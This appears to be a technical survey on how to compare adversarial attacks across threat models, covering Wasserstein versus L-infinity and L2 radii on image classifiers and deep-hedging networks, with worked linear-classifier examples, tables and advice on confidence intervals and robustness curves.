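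They tested 18 RobustBench models: ten for CIFAR-10, four for CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNet. The direct attack moves each image's whole mass to the single point returned by the attack of Bai and colleagues. Their main comparison with it used one ResNet-18 per dataset. At order 2, choosing among candidates from Bai and colleagues' attack lowered accuracy by 6 to 15 percentage points more than the direct attack did. Across the 18 models, the gap was 6 to 16 points, except for one undefended network that was already at 0%.

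Better allocation explains only part of the gap. The candidates also included results from a second run at four times the radius, and bisection shortened the successful perturbations, which left more of the budget for other images. Across four attacks and the three datasets, adding bisection lowered average accuracy by 3 to 20 points at orders 1 and 2.

Le and colleagues' own search produced the lowest order-2 accuracy on every model, tying at zero on the undefended one. The published search has no step that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. Unless the code adds one, some of this advantage may come from images with pixel values outside that range, which ordinary image files can't store.

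The next table converts the lowest accuracies they found for the three ResNet-18 models into ASRs, with an L-infinity cost throughout.

| Dataset and radius | Clean accuracy | ASR, per sample | ASR, order 2 | ASR, order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 84.6% | 34% | 70% | 85% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 65.5% | 58% | 94% | 100% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 52.9% | 52% | 95% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate against the same model at the same radius, in the same units, ranges from 34% to 85% depending on the order of the Wasserstein distance, so a distributional radius is incomplete without its order.

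Clean accuracy affects these figures too. The budget is an average over all test images, but the attacker does not need to change images that the model already misclassifies. If A is the clean accuracy, the radius available for the correctly classified images is ε/A^(1/p). For p = 2, this is 1.09ε for the CIFAR-10 model and 1.37ε for the ImageNet model. The attack is therefore stronger on a less accurate model at the same nominal radius. Averaging the budget over only the correctly classified images would remove this effect.

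### Price paths instead of images

*Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (He, Sutter and Gonon, 2025) applies the same kind of attack to finance. A bank that has sold an option can trade related assets to offset its possible loss, and deep hedging uses neural networks to choose the trades. Each sample is a simulated path of prices, and the distance between a path and its altered version is the largest difference between them on any date.

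The loss in their main experiment is the conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst share s of outcomes. Small changes to paths outside that share don't affect the loss, so those paths have zero gradient, and an attacker does better by perturbing some paths more than others. For small radii, a per-path attack raises the loss by ε times the mean of ‖gᵢ‖₁, and an order-2 attack raises it by ε times the root mean square of ‖gᵢ‖₁. The second increase is larger by a factor of at least 1/√s, which is 1.4 if the measure covers the worst half of outcomes and 4.5 if it covers the worst 5%.

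The published losses are for two attacks that search the distributional ball. One is from Bai and colleagues. The other writes each perturbation as a size times a direction and updates the size and direction separately. Both attacks could change either prices alone or prices and the variance of the price process.

| Radius | Prices only, first method | Prices only, size and direction | Prices and variance, size and direction |
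|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.93 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| 0.01 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.97 |
| 0.1 | 2.44 | 2.45 | 2.47 |
| 0.3 | 4.51 | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| 0.5 | 7.54 | 8.07 | 7.74 |

The methods hardly differ at small radii, where the first-order approximation is good. At a radius of 0.5, extending the initial slope would predict a loss of about 3.7, less than half of what the attacks reached. The last row contains another sign of incomplete search. An attacker who may change both prices and variance can leave the variance alone, so the best loss for that attacker must be at least the 8.07 reached by changing prices alone, but the search found only 7.74.

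### Does an average budget describe an attacker?

An average budget suits an attacker who has limited money or effort to spend on changes and wants to cause as many errors as possible. A spammer trying to get images past a filter would leave alone those that already pass, alter the easy ones and give up on the hopeless ones. A fixed limit per image doesn't let the spammer move effort from one image to another.

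Such an attacker doesn't need to know the whole test set in advance, although Bai and colleagues assume one who knows the data distribution. The best strategy is to fool the model on every image within distance t of an error, and an attacker can apply that rule to one image at a time. Choosing t requires only a rough idea of how far typical images are from an error.

A limit based on visibility is much harder to average across images. Suppose the attacker moves one image by 4ε and leaves 15 others unchanged, which uses the same order-2 budget as moving all 16 by ε. The 15 unchanged images don't make the 4ε change less noticeable to someone looking at the altered one. Separate attackers who each want one particular image misclassified can't share a budget either. In these cases the per-sample ball describes the threat better, and the extra success of a distributional attack comes from changes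 that the threat model was meant to exclude.

The ball can also describe how future data may differ from a finite test set, with no attacker involved. In the hedging experiments of He and colleagues, networks trained against distributional attacks on 5,000 paths had an average loss of 2.86 on a million new paths, compared with 6.21 after ordinary training. With 100,000 training paths, both losses were close to 1.95. The best radius for price attacks fell from 0.3 to 0.01 as the training set grew from 5,000 to 100,000 paths, as expected if the radius represents sampling error. However, training against small distributional attacks works much like a penalty on large gradients, which might help when data is scarce even if the ball doesn't represent sampling error.

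In *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets*, Schneider, Looser and colleagues (2026) derive a radius from this interpretation. They assume that the distribution of market paths moves by at most ϱ per period, then choose a ball that contains the next period's distribution with a stated probability. The radius is the sum of a drift term and a sampling-error term. For the order-2 Wasserstein distance, the drift term is about 6.2ϱ when the last 10 periods are weighted equally. Using the last 100 periods instead raises it to about 58ϱ but reduces the sampling error. They also add a second budget for changing how often each path occurs, since a market may drift by repeating familiar paths in new proportions.

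This reading is less useful for images. The bound that Bai and colleagues use for the distance between a sample and the distribution it was drawn from shrinks as N^(−1/n), where N is the sample size and n is the number of coordinates. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so ten thousand times as much data would lower the bound by only 0.3%. An image radius of 8/255 therefore has no clear basis in sampling error and has to be justified another way.

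Reporting t, or the largest realised change, beside the average radius would help readers judge whether an image attack's changes are acceptably small. If an order-2 attack at 8/255 fools a model with images up to 20/255 from the originals, a per-sample attack at 20/255 would do at least as well.

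## Cases where the matching rule decides which attack looks stronger

We can test the matching rules by hand on a linear classifier, because the best attack in each ball has a formula. A weak optimiser therefore can't distort the result, and any change in the ranking comes from the rule used to set the radii.

A linear classifier with one weight wᵢ per pixel computes the score Σwᵢxᵢ + b and chooses between two labels by the score's sign. If the score starts out negative, the attacker has to raise it past zero, and the amount it has to rise is the margin. In an L-infinity ball of radius r, the best attack moves every pixel by r in the direction of its weight's sign, which raises the score by r‖w‖₁ as long as no pixel leaves the range from 0 to 1.

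### The largest effect in a Wasserstein ball

Moving one unit of intensity from pixel i to pixel j raises the score by wⱼ − wᵢ and uses Cᵢⱼ of the transport budget εS, where Cᵢⱼ is the distance between the pixels. The best return on the budget is therefore the steepest slope of the weights,

L = max (wⱼ − wᵢ)/Cᵢⱼ, over all pairs of different pixels.

No attack in the ball can raise the score by more than εS·L. The proof uses Kantorovich duality, a standard theorem about transport. It equates the least transport that turns x into z with the largest value of Σφᵢ(zᵢ − xᵢ), where the numbers φᵢ can be anything whose slope between two pixels never exceeds 1. The weights divided by L meet that condition, so for any z in the ball

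Σwᵢ(zᵢ − xᵢ)/L ≤ least transport from x to z ≤ εS.

Multiplying by L, the steepest slope, gives the bound. L is the Wasserstein counterpart of the dual norms for Lp balls, but it also depends on where the weights are. Shuffling the weights among the pixels can change L a great deal while leaving ‖w‖₁ and ‖w‖₂ unchanged.

An attacker can reach the bound only if there is enough intensity in the right places. Wu and colleagues derive an exact dual for the linear step of their Frank–Wolfe attack, and for this classifier it becomes

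largest rise = min over λ ≥ 0 of [λεS + Σᵢ xᵢ maxⱼ(wⱼ − wᵢ − λCᵢⱼ)].

Here λ is a penalty per unit of transport, and the sum is the largest net gain available from moving the image's intensity under that penalty. At λ = L no move gives a net gain, so the sum is zero and the formula gives εS·L. If the budget exceeds what the available intensity can use, a smaller λ gives a smaller total, and the true maximum is below εS·L. The formula ignores the upper limit on pixel values, which needs a separate check.

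### Four classifiers and one grey image

Let the image be a single 32 × 32 channel with every value at 0.47, so S is 481, and let r be 8/255. The first classifier has weights of a and −a in a checkerboard. Neighbouring weights differ by 2a, so L = 2a, and ‖w‖₁ is 1,024a. The second has weights that rise in equal steps from −a in the left column to a in the right, so L is only 2a/31, and ‖w‖₁ is about 529a. The other two classifiers are extreme cases for comparison. One gives weight a to a single pixel and zero to the rest, and the other gives weight a to every pixel.

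The table shows the largest rise in score, in multiples of a.

| Weights | L-infinity, r = 8/255 | Wasserstein, εS = r | Wasserstein, ε = 0.1 | Wasserstein, εS = 8,192r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixel | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Checkerboard | 32.1 | 0.063 | 96.3 | 481 |
| Ramp | 16.6 | 0.0020 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| All equal | 32.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When εS = r, the L-infinity ball contains the Wasserstein ball. The Wasserstein attack then achieves 1/512 of the L-infinity attack's effect on the checkerboard and 1/8,192 on the ramp.

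At εS = 8,192r, the Wasserstein ball is just large enough to contain the left-to-right change from the section on largest-norm matching, which is also the best L-infinity attack on the ramp. The two attacks have exactly the same effect on the ramp, but the Wasserstein attack has 15 times the effect of the L-infinity attack on the checkerboard. Reaching the slope bound of 16 times would take the full budget of 257 units of transport, but the pixels with negative weights hold only 241 units of intensity, and the attacker gains nothing more after moving all of it one pixel. The receiving pixels end at 0.94, within range.

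In the column for ε = 0.1, the radius Wong and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, the Wasserstein attack is three times as strong as the L-infinity attack on the checkerboard classifier and less than a fifth as strong on the ramp classifier. The stronger attack differs between the two classifiers at any transport budget between 512r and 8,192r (ε between 0.033 and 0.53 for this image). Matching by damage would give a budget of 512r for the checkerboard classifier and 8,192r, 16 times as large, for the ramp classifier.

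L2 attacks are much easier to match on these two classifiers. First-order matching, which is exact for a linear classifier, gives an L2 radius of 32r for the checkerboard and 27.7r for the ramp, so a single conversion factor would be wrong by at most 15%.

No Wasserstein radius matches the classifier with equal weights, because its score depends only on total brightness, which a Wasserstein attack can't change. Fawzi and colleagues describe such a classifier that works well on artificial images of vertical and horizontal lines. Every pixel is brighter by a small constant in the vertical images and darker by the same constant in the horizontal ones, so adding up the pixels gives perfect accuracy without using the line's direction. An L-infinity attack with a radius just above that constant defeats the classifier, while a pixel Wasserstein attack on the vertical images fails at any radius.

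### From effects to successes

An attack succeeds if its effect exceeds the margin. On the grey image, the positive and negative weights of the checkerboard and the ramp cancel, so the margin is −b and can take any value. Here are the outcomes for margins of 10a and 50a.

| Classifier and margin | L-infinity, r = 8/255 | Wasserstein, εS = r | Wasserstein, ε = 0.1 | Wasserstein, εS = 8,192r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
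| Checkerboard, 10a | success | failure | success | success |
| Checkerboard, 50a | failure | failure | success | success |
| Ramp, 10a | success | failure | failure | success |
| Ramp, 50a | failure | failure | failure | failure |

The L-infinity attack succeeds in two of the four cases. The Wasserstein attack succeeds in none, two or three, depending on the radius, so it can look weaker, equal or stronger. The attacks tie at ε = 0.1, but each succeeds in one case where the other fails.

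Huang and colleagues use a similar calculation for neural networks. They divide each image's margin by the largest drop that the gradient predicts within the ball, and call the result margin slack. On a linear classifier the prediction is exact, so an attack succeeds when the slack is below 1. The checkerboard with a margin of 50a has a slack of 1.56 against the L-infinity attack and 0.52 against the Wasserstein attack at ε = 0.1. A network requires two corrections, one for how far a one-step attack falls short of the predicted drop and one for the extra drop that further steps achieve.

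Their data suggest that the predicted drop is a useful unit. Their drift measure, the extra drop divided by the predicted drop, had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the accuracy later lost to longer attacks. The correlation was 0.580 without division and 0.488 when they divided by the clean margin instead. These are L2 results, and nobody has reported the equivalent for Wasserstein attacks.

### What should be equal

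Researchers disagree about which quantity a fair comparison should hold equal. Fawzi and colleagues measure scale by the volume of the set of allowed changes. Chen and colleagues, who studied transfer attacks, measure it from the perturbation that the attack returns. Duhme and colleagues measure it by the outcome, because they argue that most papers choose radii arbitrarily and justify them by looking at a few altered images.

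On the ramp classifier, a Wasserstein attacker with 257 units of transport can take 0.26 from each pixel in the left column and add it to the pixel at the other end of the row. This changes 64 pixels and raises the score by 16.6a. The L-infinity attack gets the same rise by changing all 1,024 pixels by 0.031. The two perturbations have the same effect on the score and the same Wasserstein size, but the first has half the L1 norm, twice the L2 norm and eight times the L-infinity norm. They are equal for someone measuring damage to this classifier, but someone who cares about visibility would hardly call them equal.

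A second disagreement is whether one number can represent a model's robustness. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) proposes the area under the curve of accuracy against radius, up to a chosen maximum. This uses more information than accuracy at one radius, but the choice of maximum can change which model ranks higher. Suppose one model keeps 80% accuracy up to a radius of 4/255 and 20% beyond it, while another keeps 45% throughout. The first model's average accuracy is 50% with a maximum of 8/255, ahead of the second's 45%, but it falls to 35% with a maximum of 16/255. Averaging over several kinds of attack also requires choosing which attacks to include. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to adversarial examples, describes earlier metrics that report both average and worst-case performance over nine attacks at 20 strengths, which at least shows when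 a model with a good average does badly in the worst case.

Some of the dispute comes from people asking different questions. Comparing models may not require converting between radii, even when the answer depends on the norm. Suppose the checkerboard classifier has a margin of 30a and the ramp classifier has a margin of 10a. An L-infinity attacker needs a radius of 7.5/255 to fool the checkerboard classifier and 4.8/255 to fool the ramp classifier. A Wasserstein attacker needs 15 units of transport for the checkerboard classifier and 155 for the ramp classifier. The checkerboard classifier is therefore more robust to L-infinity attacks and the ramp classifier is more robust to Wasserstein attacks, regardless of how the radii are converted.

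### Which rule suits which question

| Question | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|
| Does a proof for one ball also cover another? | Largest-norm matching, using the enclosing ball |
| Do two balls contain the same amount of input space? | Equal volume, where the volume exists |
| How do the perturbations of two equally damaging attacks differ in shape, visibility or transfer? | Equal damage on a stated model |
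| Does an attack do more harm because of its pattern or because its perturbations are larger? | Equal realised size, image by image, in a stated norm |
| Which of two attacks searches better? | The same ball and radius for both |
| Which of two models is more robust? | Both models in each ball, with separate rankings |
| Which threat is worse for a system in use? | Radii based on the attackers' costs or on what people notice |

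Neither the norm nor the model contains the information needed to judge which threat is worse. Matching attacks by the damage they do is a poor substitute for that information, because it makes two threats look equally serious even if one requires changes that anybody would notice.

### Comparing success rates at a stated scale

Once the radii are set, both attacks should run on the same correctly classified images. This is easy when both attacks target one model. Two models misclassify different clean images, so a comparison between them should either use only the images that both classify correctly or report each model's clean accuracy beside the attack success rates.

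The attacks also need the same goal. An untargeted attack can aim for the nearest wrong label, while a targeted attack has to reach a particular one. Suppose the nearest wrong label is 10a away and another is 40a away, both with the checkerboard weights. The L-infinity attack succeeds when it is untargeted and fails when it targets the second label. Comparing an untargeted attack in one ball with a targeted attack in another would mix the effect of the goal with the effect of the ball.

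A single radius is rarely enough. In a survey of 22 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found that 12 reported results at only one. Their own measurements on CIFAR-10 show the risk. Of four networks trained to be robust, the adversarially trained one had the lowest error at an L-infinity radius of 1/255, at 38%, and the highest at 8/255, at 92%. A network trained on a provable bound had errors of 43% and 73% at the same radii. (These rates include images that the networks misclassify without an attack.)

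Risse and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between any two finite lists of radii with none in common. Some dataset and pair of classifiers exist for which the first classifier is more robust at every radius on one list and the second is more robust at every radius on the other. Papers should therefore show each classifier's whole robustness curve and state where any curves cross.

Crossings between two attacks' curves depend on the conversion rule, because their radii need a common axis, whereas crossings between two models in one ball don't. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proved that on a linear classifier, changing between the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms only stretches or compresses the curve of error against radius. So if the pixel limits don't interfere, one attack does at least as well as the other at every radius, and the conversion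 factor decides which. It is the L2 attack if the L2 radius is set to more than ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times the L-infinity radius, and the L-infinity attack if it is set to less.

Wasserstein curves don't follow this pattern exactly, since the intensity available to the attacker varies between images and can run out. Curved decision boundaries break the pattern even for ordinary norms. Göpfert and colleagues place points at an L2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabola, so the L2 error jumps from zero to 100% at that radius. The L1 and L-infinity errors rise in steps, so no single factor can make the curves match.

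### How large a difference is real

Even an exact attack's success rate is uncertain, because the test images are a sample. Suppose an L-infinity attack fools 620 of 1,000 correctly classified images and a Wasserstein attack fools 580. Each rate has a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If the attacks had been run on two separate samples of 1,000, the 4-point difference would have a margin of error of 4.3 points, so chance could explain it.

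When both attacks run on the same images, the uncertainty depends on how often exactly one of them succeeds. If the first attack alone succeeds on b images and the second alone on c, the margin of error for the difference is about

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

where n is the number of images. The same two success rates can give quite different margins:

| Only L-infinity succeeds | Only Wasserstein succeeds | Both succeed | Difference and 95% margin |
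|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 550 | 4.0 ± 1.9 points |
| 240 | 200 | 380 | 4.0 ± 4.1 points |

In the first row, the L-infinity attack is clearly stronger at these radii. In the second, the evidence that either attack is stronger is weak. The counts are more useful than the ranking there, because 440 images are vulnerable to only one of the two attacks, and a defender who tested with either attack alone would miss at least 200 vulnerable images.

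Shirian and colleagues bootstrap their intervals for paired differences by resampling the images 2,000 times, keeping each image's results together. The same method can give an interval for the radius at which two curves cross. That interval may be wide even when the rates are precise. For example, if the gap between two curves changes by 1 point for each 1/255 of radius, an error of 2 points in the gap moves the crossing by 2/255.

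None of these intervals covers variation between attack runs or between training runs of the same model, which must be measured with separate repeats. The intervals are also computed with a fixed conversion rule. Reporting the result under two plausible rules would show whether the ranking depends on that choice.

### Separate curves or a common scale

No matching rule suits every purpose, so there is a good case for publishing one curve per ball and leaving the radii unconverted. The curves contain all the measured success rates, and readers can apply whichever conversion fits their problem. Göpfert and colleagues proposed curves partly to separate the study of robustness from the choice of radius and norm.

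Curves alone aren't always enough for choosing a model. Risse and colleagues, who recommend curves as the standard tool, accept that people still need a way to judge whether a perturbation is small or large, especially when curves cross. They suggest comparing it with the distances between images from different classes. In a sample of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the closest pair from different classes is 0.27 apart in L-infinity, 3.61 in L2 and 131 in L1. For German traffic signs, the L-infinity figure is only 0.07, so the same radius is a much larger change relative to the differences between classes.

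A classifier must begin to trade accuracy for robustness once the radius reaches half the distance between the closest pair, not the full distance as they say. At half the distance, the midpoint between the two images is in both balls, and the classifier can give it only one label. For traffic signs, half the distance is 0.035, slightly more than 8/255.

The CIFAR-10 radii that Croce and Hein paired are fairly similar shares of these distances, at 12% for L-infinity, 14% for L2 and 9% for L1. This may be a better reason for using them together than any of the geometric rules, but it depends on the closest pair in one sample, which a mislabelled image could change. Extending the idea to pixel Wasserstein distance would also require deciding how to handle images with different total brightness, since the distance between them is undefined under the equal-mass rule.

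Choosing which model to deploy requires a realistic radius for each threat and an estimate of how often each threat occurs. It doesn't require converting one radius into the other. Suppose model A has an attack success rate of 30% against L-infinity attacks and 60% against Wasserstein attacks, and model B has 50% and 40%. If every successful attack does equal harm, A is the better choice as long as fewer than half of the attacks are Wasserstein attacks. Now suppose the Wasserstein attackers can use a larger radius, at which their success rates are 90% against A and 50% against B. Model A is then better only if fewer than a third of the attacks are Wasserstein attacks.
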